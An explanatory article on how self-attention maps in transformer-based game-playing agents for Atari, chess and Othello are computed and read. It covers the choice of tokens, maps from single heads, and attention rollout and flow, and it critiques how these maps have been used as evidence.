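# Reading self-attention maps in transformer-based game-playing policies

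## How does a transformer turn a game screen or a history of play into a move?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as words, patches of an image or squares of a chessboard, and passes information between them through self-attention. Researchers introduced the design in 2017, at first for machine translation, and transformers now also play Atari games, chess, Stratego and 3D video games. For every pair of items, self-attention computes a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one item takes from the other. Researchers who want to know why a game-playing network chose a move often draw these numbers as a heat map over the screen or board, and the result looks much like a record of where the player was looking. To judge whether it is one, a reader has to know where the numbers come from and how they lead to a move.

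### Policies, values and logits

Most of these players come from reinforcement learning, which treats a game as a loop. At each step the agent receives the state of the game, or a partial view of it such as a screen image, then picks an action and receives a reward. The survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) defines the return as the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted. A policy is a function that gives each available action a probability in a given state. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following the policy.

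A policy network computes its probabilities in two steps. It first produces one raw number per action, the action's score or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates all the logits and divides each by their sum, so that an action whose logit is one unit higher than another's comes out about 2.7 times as probable. Many networks compute a value as well, from the same body but through a separate output stage, or "head". (Confusingly, the field uses "head" both for an output stage and for a unit of attention. From here on, "head" alone means the unit of attention.)

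### Inside one layer

The network first splits its input into tokens. A token can be an image patch, a whole frame, a chess square, a past action or a target score. The network then turns each token into a vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, and adds an encoding of the token's position.

A transformer then applies a stack of layers. In each layer, three learned matrices map every token's vector to a query, a key and a value vector (no relation to the value of a state). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. With the queries, keys and value vectors of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

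Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query vector, and the division by √d helps to keep training stable. The softmax runs along each row separately, and its result is the attention matrix, with one row and one column per token.

Row i of this matrix holds the attention weights that token i gives to every token, including itself. These weights are never negative and always sum to one, even when no token holds anything useful. Suppose a token in a three-token input has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the layer updates the token by blending the three value vectors in those proportions. Column j holds the weights that all the tokens give to token j, and these don't have to sum to one.

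Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own three matrices and therefore its own attention matrix. The layer joins the heads' results and mixes them with another linear map. A residual connection then adds the layer's input to the result, so a token can keep its earlier content even if its row of the attention matrix gives almost no weight to the token itself. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, with another residual connection around it.

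In the first layer, the vector labelled "top-left patch" holds only that patch. From the second layer on, it also holds whatever earlier layers moved into it, so a large weight on that token in a layer 5 attention map may reflect content from the other side of the screen.

### Three designs

The vision transformer treats an image as a grid of patches. It flattens each patch, maps it linearly to a token and adds a position encoding. Most versions also add a class token, an extra learned vector that collects information but doesn't correspond to any part of the image. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) applies this design to reinforcement learning and uses the final state of the class token to represent the whole image. The input to the Atari agent in *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024) is a class token, followed by a set of observation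 tokens and then a memory token that carries information over from earlier steps.

A decision transformer reads a history of play instead of a single picture. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats playing a game as continuing a sequence in which each step is three tokens: a return-to-go (the sum of rewards still to come), a state and an action. During training, the return-to-go comes from recorded games, including badly played ones, and the network learns which actions went with which outcomes. During play, the user sets the first return-to-go to a high score, and the program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the network could learn to copy the recorded action it is supposed to predict.

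Board games have a more natural unit, the square. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally pairs a neural network with a tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network's policy alone, which picks a move in one pass. The version it studies has 64 tokens, one per square, and 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. It uses no causal mask, since no square comes before another. For each square, the network computes one vector for the square as the start of a move and another for the square as a destination. The dot product of a start vector and a destination vector is the logit for that move, which gives a 64 × 64 table. The network then excludes illegal moves and applies a softmax to the rest.

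Leela's attention differs from the textbook formula in that a component called smolgen adds a term, computed from the whole board, to the scores before the softmax. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in a newer architecture, which has since been built into Leela. In the paper's example, the token for a white rook on c1 gets high dot-product scores for important pieces anywhere on the board, while the added term favours squares a rook's move away. Together they single out a pinned black knight on c5. An attention map shows only the combined result, so a reader can't tell from it which part produced a given weight.

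Leela's input also encodes board geometry. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) documents that each input token includes 64 numbers marking which squares some piece could reach from that token's square in one move on an empty board. Heads whose weights follow knight moves or diagonals are therefore less surprising than they seem.

### The choice of token decides which maps are possible

Each attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens. The attention matrix therefore has no detail finer than a token, which rules out some maps that people would like to have.

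The clearest case is Chen and colleagues' original Atari Decision Transformer, which passes each observation through the convolutional encoder from the earlier DQN agent and then through a linear layer that reduces the output to a single token. With a context of 30 steps (50 for Pong), the transformer handles about 90 tokens, of which 30 are observations. Its attention weights can show that the network used the observation from twelve steps back, but not whether it used the ball or the paddle, because both are already combined in one vector before attention starts. Mapping which parts of the screen this agent uses requires another method, such as computing gradients through the encoder or changing the pixels.

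In his master's thesis at Freiburg, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2023) tried to build Atari agents whose attention could be laid over the screen. One of his transformer agents played well, but it encoded each image as a single one-dimensional token, which he reports ruled out spatial maps. He then put a transformer behind an older spatial-attention front end, but found that the resulting maps did not explain the agent's actions well enough. His final model, a vision transformer over image patches, produced maps that he judged to be better.

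In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) kept the sequence format but used image patches. They trained one network on 41 Atari games and cut each 84 × 84 frame into a 6 × 6 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each step of play therefore takes 39 tokens: 36 patches, a return, an action and a reward. They also relaxed the causal mask so that patches of the same frame can attend to one another in both directions, because all parts of a frame occur at the same time. Under a strict mask, more tokens could attend to patches early in the reading order, so any attention map that sums weights over all tokens would be biased towards the top-left corner.

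Splitting each frame into patches adds tokens, and the attention matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues feed their network only four frames at a time, 156 tokens in all. If each observation in the 30-step Decision Transformer took 36 tokens instead of one, the sequence would grow from 90 tokens to 1,140 and each attention matrix from 8,100 entries to about 1.3 million. So designers tend to choose either a long history or a detailed screen. *StARformer* (2021) tries to avoid this trade-off with two transformers, one over the patches within a step and one over the sequence of steps. Patches may still be coarse for some games. In Pong, the ball fits easily inside one 14-pixel square, along with a lot of empty background.

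Board games have the same problem in milder forms. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plays a strategy game on a grid, and each of its spatial tokens covers a 3 × 3 block of cells. Its policy scores moves cell by cell, so its attention maps are always coarser than its choices. Two more tokens hold the recent history of the opponent's army size and land, and attention on those doesn't correspond to any place on the board. Each of Leela's tokens represents a single square but combines information from several points in the game. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), each token includes the piece on that square now and in the seven previous positions, so high attention on e4 could refer to any of the eight. Jenner and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by retraining their copy of Leela to play without the history.

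Chess also shows how much the choice of tokens can vary within a single game. Monroe and colleagues use the 64 squares as tokens and compare this design with three earlier ones. ALLIE, a model of human play, represents a position by the moves that led to it, so its attention is over moves. MAIA-2 uses the channels of a convolutional network as tokens, and because each channel spans the whole board, its attention can't be mapped onto squares. A third network uses 77 tokens, the 64 squares plus other facts about the position. Monroe and colleagues say their design makes attention attributable to squares in a way that earlier ones did not naturally support. This is clearly true of ALLIE and MAIA-2, but less so of the 77-token network, which also has a token for each square.

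A paper with "transformer" in its title may not describe a model with attention maps either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Swin Transformers* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2022) cuts Atari frames into 784 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which would allow very detailed maps. But it implements its "self-attention" as a grouped convolution, which applies the same learned weights to every frame, so there are no softmax rows that change with the frame to draw as a map.

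### Which row to read

An attention matrix has one row per token, and most rows give little direct information about the move. The natural row to start with is that of the output token, whose final state the policy uses to compute its action. Finding this token takes some care because its position varies by design.

The class token's row of the attention matrix, without the entry for the token itself, can be reshaped into a grid over the screen. In the Atari agent with the memory token, some of the attention in that row goes to memory, and a heat map of the screen omits it without any indication.

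In the Decision Transformer, the output token is the latest state token. Chen and colleagues train the network to predict each action from the state just before it, but their pseudocode stores the result under the name "actions", which could easily send a reader to the wrong row. Lee and colleagues put the return after the patches, so their network predicts the action from the return token. When the network chooses an action, that token's row covers 144 patches and ten return, action and reward tokens. Only the patches can be drawn as images, in four small screens. The network predicts the return from the last patch of the frame, so that patch's row relates to predicting the return rather than choosing the action.

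Newer agents for 3D games often have a token dedicated to producing the action. *TaskFrame* (2026) adds a learned action query to each frame and decodes both the keyboard and the mouse action from the state at that position, so a key press and a camera turn share one attention row. *Pixels to Play* (2025) instead generates the parts of an action one after another, so each part has its own row. It also places a few "thinking" tokens between the frame and the action to allow extra computation. Attention weight on a thinking token doesn't correspond to any particular pixel, so one would have to check what that token attended to in the previous layer.

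Leela has no single output token. The logit for a knight move from g1 to f3 depends only on the final states of those two squares, so a map for that move needs their two rows, and a map for another move needs a different pair. Leela's value stage takes in all 64 squares. Chessformer's value stage averages over the squares, so the matching map is the average of all 64 rows. The Stratego agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) has an extra token for value prediction alongside its square tokens, and scores moves by matching queries with keys, much as Leela does. In all three models, the evaluation and the move need separate maps.

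Even the right row comes from only one head in one layer. The Atari Decision Transformer has 6 layers of 8 heads, which makes 48 attention matrices for every decision. The largest network of Lee and colleagues has 200, and Jenner and colleagues' Leela has 360. Anyone reading these maps first has to combine the matrices into one picture, even though each layer works on tokens that earlier layers have already mixed. Two ways to do this are attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices together, and attention flow, which treats them as a network of pipes. The reader then has to check the picture, either with perturbation saliency, which alters parts of the input and measures how the policy's output changes, or by switching off attention inside the network.

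## What do single attention heads in game-playing transformers look at?

The simplest way to avoid combining hundreds of attention matrices is to draw one at a time. A researcher picks a head, takes one row of its matrix and colours each patch or square by its weight. Saying that the head "attends to the ball" then means only that the row puts much of its weight on patches containing the ball.

Heat maps are a common way to explain an agent's decisions. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found that most methods that explain an action by rating parts of the input use saliency maps, which highlight the parts that matter. Attention maps require especially little extra computation because the network already computes the weights.

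### Players, paddles and balls

Lee and colleagues examined the attention of their 41-game Atari network in a short appendix. A figure marks in red the patches that certain heads attended to when the network predicted its next action. They report that heads consistently attend to the player's character, the free space it can move into, other objects, and features of the environment.

This is weak evidence, partly because those four categories cover most of an Atari screen. A head would count as a miss only if it attended mostly to something like the score display or background that the player can't reach. The patches are also so coarse that one containing the player will often contain free space too.

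*StARformer* makes more specific claims about an agent playing Breakout. The part of the network that handles a single time step cuts the screen into 144 patches of 7 × 7 pixels and adds an action token and a reward token. The maps show how much the action token attends to each patch. In head 1, the bright region lies around the paddle and changes shape with the action. For "right", it points to the right of the paddle, and the maps for "left" and "stay" differ accordingly. In head 2, the bright region follows the ball, except when the ball is out of bounds, too close to the paddle or indistinguishable among the bricks.

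The action token holds the action that the agent has just taken. The network predicts the next action from a different token, in the part that handles the whole sequence, so the directional pattern doesn't show the network evaluating a move to the right. The agent's input also stacks four successive frames, so a moving paddle leaves a trail of earlier positions, and a lopsided bright region might follow that trail. The maps come from actual play, where the last action and the paddle's motion go together. Changing the action token while keeping the same stacked frames would separate their effects.

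The exceptions for head 2 also matter because the ball in Breakout is often near the paddle or among the bricks. The paper doesn't count the frames in which the head attended to the ball, so a reader can't tell whether the head tracks the ball reliably or only perhaps half of the time.

### A separate map for each action

Atari agents usually compute the scores of all actions from the same row, so a single map has to serve for every action. Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, designed an agent that avoids this. For each action a in state s, it estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking that action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. It builds Q from two parts:

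Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (the mean of A over all actions)

Here V is the value of the state, and A, the advantage, measures how good one action is relative to the others.

A convolutional network reduces the screen to a 7 × 7 grid of tokens. A transformer encoder applies self-attention to these 49 tokens, and the agent computes the state value, V, from the result. The decoder has one learned query per action. Each query attends to the encoder's 49 outputs, and its final state gives that action's advantage. "Left" and "right" therefore have separate attention maps over the same frame, and the encoder provides another for the state value.

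In Breakout, the encoder's maps are bright at the paddle when it hits the ball, and at the part of the wall with the fewest bricks, where the ball can break through and destroy many more bricks from above. The decoder's maps for "left" and "right" are bright on the matching side of the paddle. In a second frame, with the ball about to arrive, the maps for all four actions are bright at the paddle, and brighter for actions with a higher Q-value. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the encoder's maps are bright at fish throughout, but at the oxygen gauge only in frames where the oxygen runs out. In Kung Fu Master and Boxing, the decoder's maps for moving left and right are bright on the matching side of the player, and its maps for attacks are bright on the opponent.

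The oxygen gauge is the best of these examples. It stays in one place, so a fixed preference for that part of the screen can't explain why its brightness changes.

The decoder maps are less convincing. Itaya and colleagues treat each token as one cell, about 12 pixels wide, in a 7 × 7 grid. But the filter sizes they list imply that each token draws on a region 36 pixels wide, more than 40 per cent of the screen's width, and the encoder then mixes the tokens further. A bright cell to the right of the paddle can therefore easily contain information about the paddle itself, or about what is to its left.

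Their account of Seaquest also doesn't fit their conclusion that the maps mark fish in the direction of travel. They write that the map for moving up and right marks a fish at the upper left, and that the map for moving down and right marks one at the lower left. "Left" may be a mistake, but as written, the marked fish match the direction of travel only vertically.

The paper points out that "fire" has the same effect as doing nothing in Breakout. If the maps show what an action would affect, the maps for those two actions should match, but the paper doesn't discuss whether they do. It also doesn't explain how it combines its four heads into one picture, so these are not strictly maps of single heads.

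### Chess heads that follow a piece's moves

Chess produces the clearest patterns, because a map can match a rule of the game exactly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* examines CF-240M, a network with 15 layers of 32 heads. According to the paper, most heads represent the movement of one type of piece. Each map shows the attention row for one chosen square, with bright values on, for example, the squares a knight's move away or the diagonals a bishop would use. The paper's four examples come from layers 1, 5 and 15, so such heads occur at both ends of the network. Their maps change little from one position to the next, and a head keeps its pattern even when no piece of that type is left on the board.

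One head in layer 1 always attends to the opponent's queen. Another, in layer 2, attends to squares of the same colour as the chosen square, which may help the network judge bishops, since a bishop stays on squares of one colour. A head in layer 15 spreads its weight almost evenly over the opponent's pieces. A head in layer 11 attends to pieces that can move to the chosen square. Heads of this last type appear in networks of different sizes, always in the second half of the layers, and the paper suggests that they rely on information about piece movement from earlier layers. Distance on the board has little effect on the weights, and squares rarely attend to themselves, whereas tokens in language models often do.

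The queen head and a knight head both look like chess knowledge, but the queen head reveals more about the current position. Its map changes if the queen moves from d8 to h4. A knight head's map for f3 is bright on g1, e1, d2, h2, d4, h4, e5 and g5, whether or not those squares are occupied.

### Why a map can stay the same when the position changes

The formula for the scores shows how this can happen. CF-240M learns extra vectors for every pair of squares and adds them to the queries and keys. Write q for the query of square i, k for the key of square j, and a and b for the two vectors that belong to the pair. The score before the softmax is then

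(q + a) · (k + b) / √d = (q · k + q · b + a · k + a · b) / √d

The last term, a · b, does not depend on the board state, so after training it is a fixed number for each pair of squares in each head. If it outweighs the other three terms, the head produces nearly the same map in every position.

Suppose this fixed part of the score is 4 for squares a knight's move away and 0 for all others, and the other terms are zero. For a square near the centre, which has eight such squares, the softmax gives those eight 89 per cent of the weight, about 11 per cent each, even on an empty board. If something on the board adds 1 to the score of one of them, that square's weight rises to 25 per cent. The position has changed the map, but a reader who sees only this map will mostly notice the knight pattern.

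A head like this always takes information from the same squares. Only the information changes, and it is in the value vectors, which the map doesn't show. So a bright g1 in the row for f3 is no evidence that the knight on g1 matters to the current move, because the map would look the same if g1 were empty. The knight may matter a lot, but finding out requires intervening inside the network, as Jenner and colleagues did in Leela.

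Monroe and colleagues measured how stable the patterns are in Chessformer. Like Leela, Chessformer adds a term computed from the whole board to the dot-product scores. The network builds this term, the geometric attention bias, by mixing learned templates, so it can change with the position. They ran MAIA-3, a Chessformer that predicts human moves, on 30,000 random positions from online blitz games and analysed the dot-product scores and the bias separately. They first compared rows for the same head and square across positions, then compared rows for different squares within one position.

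| Mean correlation between rows | Geometric bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The geometric part gives each square its own pattern, which mostly stays the same from one position to the next. The dot-product part changes with the position but favours much the same squares whichever square is attending. If the dot-product map for a white rook is bright on a black knight, the map for a pawn on the other side of the board is probably bright there too. The bright squares then depend more on which pieces stand out in the position than on the rook.

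Unlike the maps described so far, these numbers come from a large random sample. But correlations don't depend on the scale of the scores. If the geometric scores range over ten units and the dot products over one, the final map will hardly change between positions. If the ranges are swapped, it will change a great deal, yet the correlations will be the same. Monroe and colleagues don't report correlations for the combined map, which is the one the network uses. They also average over all heads, so some may be rigid and others flexible.

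At least one head changes its pattern as the game progresses. In Leela-CF, the Chessformer built for playing strength, the bias in head 11 of layer 14 covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. Heads in CF-240M instead keep a piece's movement pattern after that piece has left the board. This difference may arise because Chessformer computes its bias for each board, while CF-240M's pair vectors stay fixed after training. However, the Leela-CF example covers only one head at two stages of a game.

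Maps over a list of moves can be static in the same way. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, studied Othello-GPT, a network that reads an Othello game as a sequence of moves and predicts legal next moves. It was trained on random games, so it has no strategy. They found that many heads attend either to the moves of the player whose turn it is or to those of the opponent. But because the players alternate, one player's moves are every second token, so a head could produce this pattern from the position encoding alone, whatever the moves were. Games in which a player has to pass would help test this, because a pass breaks the alternation.

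The same patterns appear in a one-layer version of the network. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board state from that network's activations, but when they altered this information, the predicted moves didn't change accordingly, whereas in deeper versions they did. A head's pattern can therefore make sense for the game even if the network doesn't use the board state it encodes.

A similar mistake is easy to make with Atari games. In Breakout, the paddle moves only along the bottom of the screen, so a head that always attends most to the bottom edge will overlap with the paddle in many frames.

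### Hand-picked heads and frames

In most of these studies, the researchers chose which heads and frames to show, and the selection is often small.

| Study | Agent and game | Heads available | Heads shown | Frames or positions shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Multi-Game Decision Transformer, various Atari games | 32, 72 or 200, depending on network size | "selected", without numbers | examples from various games |
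| *StARformer* | Breakout | 24 (6 layers of 4) | two discussed, layer not given | short stretches of play |
| Itaya and colleagues | Action Q-Transformer, four Atari games | 4 per attention layer | merged, method not given | two per game for the decoder, short sequences for the encoder |
| *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* | CF-240M, chess | 480 | 8 | one map per head |
| Monroe and colleagues | MAIA-3, chess | all heads of the network | averages over all heads | 30,000 random positions |
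| Hazineh and colleagues | Othello-GPT, Othello | 64 | 64 | one sample game |

A network with enough attention heads will produce some convincing attention maps by chance. Lee and colleagues' largest network has 200 heads and divides each frame into 36 patches. If every head put its highest weight within a frame on a random patch, an average of 5.6 heads would pick the patch with the player, and the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99 per cent. If the same head also had to pick the player's patch in a second, unrelated frame, the expected number of heads would fall to about 0.15, and with a third frame to 0.004.

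Checking a few more frames is a strong test of whether a head follows the player, as long as the frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a head that always favours one patch can land on a slow-moving player many times in a row. Several of these papers use short sequences from a single stretch of play, which are much weaker evidence than the same number of frames from different games.

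Untrained networks can produce convincing maps too. Most of a typical Atari screen is plain background, so most patches have the same content, and a network with random weights gives them similar scores, apart from the effect of the position encoding. A patch containing a ball gets a different score, which is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the ball should appear as a bright spot in about half of the heads. The differences may be tiny, but a heat map that scales its colours to its own lowest and highest weights will make them look large.

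None of the studies in the table shows an untrained network for comparison. This is less of a worry for the knight heads of CF-240M, because random vectors are very unlikely to form a knight pattern around every square of the board. It matters more for the Atari maps and for Leela, whose input already encodes which squares a piece could reach.

Of the 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents that Saulières counted, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method.

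A fair display would show every head, or a random sample if there are hundreds, on random frames from many different games. It would put maps from the same architecture before training next to them, on the same colour scale, and mark the weight each token would get if the head attended to all tokens equally (1/64 for a chess square). Hazineh and colleagues come closest, as they drew all their heads and published a tally of types by layer. The tally reveals a discrepancy that readers could not have found from a few chosen examples. They write that the heads in the first four layers attend only to one player's moves or the other's, but they classed 37.5 per cent of the heads in layer 1 and 25 per cent in layer 2 as "other".

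A number would support a claim such as "this head tracks the ball" better than any picture. One could measure the share of random frames in which the brightest patch contains the ball, then compare it with the same share for an untrained network and for the head's own average map. The average map is a useful baseline because it doesn't change between frames, so a head that does no better is static. For chess, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* comes with public code for drawing attention maps, so anyone with access to the network could count how many of the other 472 heads follow a piece.

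## How do attention rollout and attention flow combine the layers?

The last layer's attention map can point to the wrong part of the input because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. This makes it unreliable as the only map for a decision, even though the policy computes its action right after that layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, described this problem in language models and proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input, attention rollout and attention flow. Both need only the attention weights. Researchers later adopted them for images, as Karim and Wildes (2023) recount in their survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*.

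### How the last layer can point to the wrong patch

A small example network has two layers, one head per layer and three tokens: an output token, a patch showing the ball and a patch showing the score. In layer 1, the output token and the ball patch each attend only to themselves, and the score patch attends only to the ball patch. In layer 2, the output token gives a weight of 0.2 to the ball patch and 0.8 to the score patch.

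In layer 1, the score patch's token takes in content from the ball patch, while the residual connection keeps the token's earlier content. When the output token attends to the score token in layer 2, it gets a mixture of the two. A heat map of layer 2 doesn't show this mixing. It is four times as bright on the score as on the ball, so a reader would probably conclude that the policy focuses on the score.

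Something similar may have happened in the language model that Abnar and Zuidema trained. Above its third layer, the output token's attention weights were almost uniform across the sentence. Abnar and Zuidema think this is because the tokens carry much the same information by that depth. If so, it makes little difference which of them the output token attends to.

### Rollout multiplies the layers

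Attention rollout assumes that each token is a blend of the tokens it attended to, in proportion to the attention weights.

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer to get one matrix W per layer. (Averaging can hide a head that matters.)
2. Account for the residual connection. If V holds the token vectors, Abnar and Zuidema approximate the layer's result as V + WV, which equals (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving W + I makes each row sum to 1 again, so the adjusted matrix is A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
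3. Multiply the adjusted matrices, starting from the first layer. With R₁ = A₁, each later layer gives Rₗ = AₗRₗ₋₁. The output token's row of the last R is the map.

Multiplying the attention matrices sums the contributions of all routes from an input token to the output token. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, so a route with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 contributes 0.2.

In the example, layer 1 becomes the following matrix after step 2:

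| Attending token, layer 1 | Output token | Ball | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer 2, only the output token's row matters, because no later layer uses the other two. Its weights were 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Halving them and adding 0.5 for the token itself gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Step 3 then gives

- output token: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
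- ball: 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3
- score: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The ball now has a higher value than the score. The output token's 0.5 doesn't correspond to any part of the screen, so a heat map would show only the other two values.

The result depends heavily on the 0.5 in step 2. Without the identity matrix, the ball would get 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 and the score would get 0, so the score's entire share comes from the assumption that a token keeps exactly half of its earlier content. The real proportion depends on the sizes of the vectors the network adds together, which rollout doesn't measure.

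Rollout can also produce a map for a single head. Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's matrix in the chosen layer by the rollout of the layers below, which still merges all heads. They advise against following one head number through all the layers, because each layer mixes the results of its heads before passing them on. Head 3 in one layer therefore has no special connection to head 3 in the next.

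### Flow treats the weights as pipes

Attention flow starts from the same adjusted matrices, but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. Every token has one node at the input and one after each layer, and pipes run from each node down to the nodes it attends to. A maximum-flow algorithm calculates, separately for each input token, the most that can flow from the output token's final node down to that input. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and every node in between must pass on as much as it receives.

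A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow takes the smallest weight along a route where rollout takes the product. Adding up the routes isn't always allowed, since two of them may share a pipe that can't carry both. The routes to any one input in the example share no pipes, so the sums are easy:

- Output token: the only route has pipes of 0.5 and 1, so the flow is 0.5.
- Ball: the direct route has pipes of 0.1 and 1 and carries 0.1. The route through the score patch has pipes of 0.4 and 0.5 and carries 0.4. The flow is 0.5.
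- Score: the only route has pipes of 0.4 and 0.5, so the flow is 0.4.

| Input token | Raw last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output token | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The flow values add up to 1.4 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. The 0.4 that runs through the score patch therefore counts in full toward both the ball's value and the score's.

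Flow is never lower than rollout for any input token. If each node divides what it receives in rollout's proportions, no connection exceeds its capacity, so rollout is one possible flow and the maximum must be at least as high. The gap can be large. In a two-layer network with 121 tokens, where every token attends equally to all of them, rollout gives each token other than the output token about 0.006, while flow gives it 0.5 because flow can fill all 121 low-capacity routes to it. A flow of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the output came from that token. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) warn in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that flow values have no absolute meaning and that readers should compare them only between tokens in the same layer of the same model.

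Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as the stricter method. It assumes that content moves exactly in proportion to the weights, and its maps concentrate on fewer tokens. Flow measures how much content could have moved, so it tends to spread similar values over a group of tokens.

Neither method can show which information the toy policy uses. The score patch's token contains information from both the ball and the score, but the part of the network that computes the action might use only one of them. The attention weights would be the same whichever it used. Finding out requires changing the ball or the score and seeing whether the action changes.

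### Tests on language models

Abnar and Zuidema made a similar comparison on sentences. Their main task was to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular because it agrees with "key", despite the distracting plural "cabinets". They trained a transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and no causal mask. It made its predictions from a class token, with 96 per cent accuracy.

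They then scored every word in two other ways. Blank-out, a form of perturbation saliency for text, replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The second method uses input gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's vector. The table shows the average rank correlation between each type of attention map and these scores over 2,000 sentences. A value of 1 means both rank the words in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

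| Map and comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, blank-out | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout, blank-out | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow, blank-out | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention, gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
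| Flow, gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with blank-out much better than raw attention does. Flow reaches its best values in earlier layers than rollout and agrees somewhat better with the gradients. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable. The correlations vary a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2 even for the best maps.

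Raw attention in layer 1 (the first column) has a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, almost as high as the best result for rollout or flow. In this network, drawing the first layer's attention alone would have worked about as well as combining the layers.

In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the identity matrix, which raises the class token's weight on itself and halves its other weights, leaving the order of the actual words unchanged. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come entirely from the class token moving up the ranking. A heat map of a game screen leaves this token out, so the three methods would agree completely in layer 1 for such maps, and the correlations in later layers might also be different.

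The evidence from the other two models is much more limited. In DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model adapted to judge whether film reviews are positive, the last-layer correlations with input gradients over 100 examples were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three are close to useless as a guide to the gradients. With BERT, a larger pretrained model, Abnar and Zuidema hid a pronoun and checked whether attention from the gap was stronger to the person who matched the model's prediction of "his" or "her". They show two examples. Rollout and flow both matched the prediction in "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", but only flow did in "Mary convinced John of [mask] love".

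These are all language models from 2020 or earlier, with sentences as input. In the verb task, one word usually decides the answer. A game screen can have over a hundred patches, and several may matter together, so a good result on verbs is weak evidence that the methods work on Atari.

A newer comparison is less favourable to rollout. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) tested explanation methods on transformers that classified five sets of texts. They masked each method's highest-ranked words, from the top 10 per cent to the top 90 per cent, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall means that the method found words the prediction depended on.

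| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, modified | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |

Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five sets, while flow does better on four. Unlike the original, however, this version of flow runs from all final tokens at once, and its definition of the capacities leaves out the identity matrix. The comparison also has no random ranking, so it's hard to judge how good a fall of 0.3 is.

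The other test masks the lowest-ranked words instead, so a smaller fall in probability is better. Rollout again does worse than raw attention on four datasets. Flow's figures for the Amazon reviews are identical in the two tests, 0.388 for the fall in probability and −1.923 for a related measure, which looks like a copying error. On the other four datasets, flow does better than raw attention on two and worse on two.

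The evidence for using rollout instead of a plain attention map comes mostly from one small network and one grammatical task. Flow has somewhat better support, but the computation it requires makes it much harder to use.

### Flow gets expensive quickly

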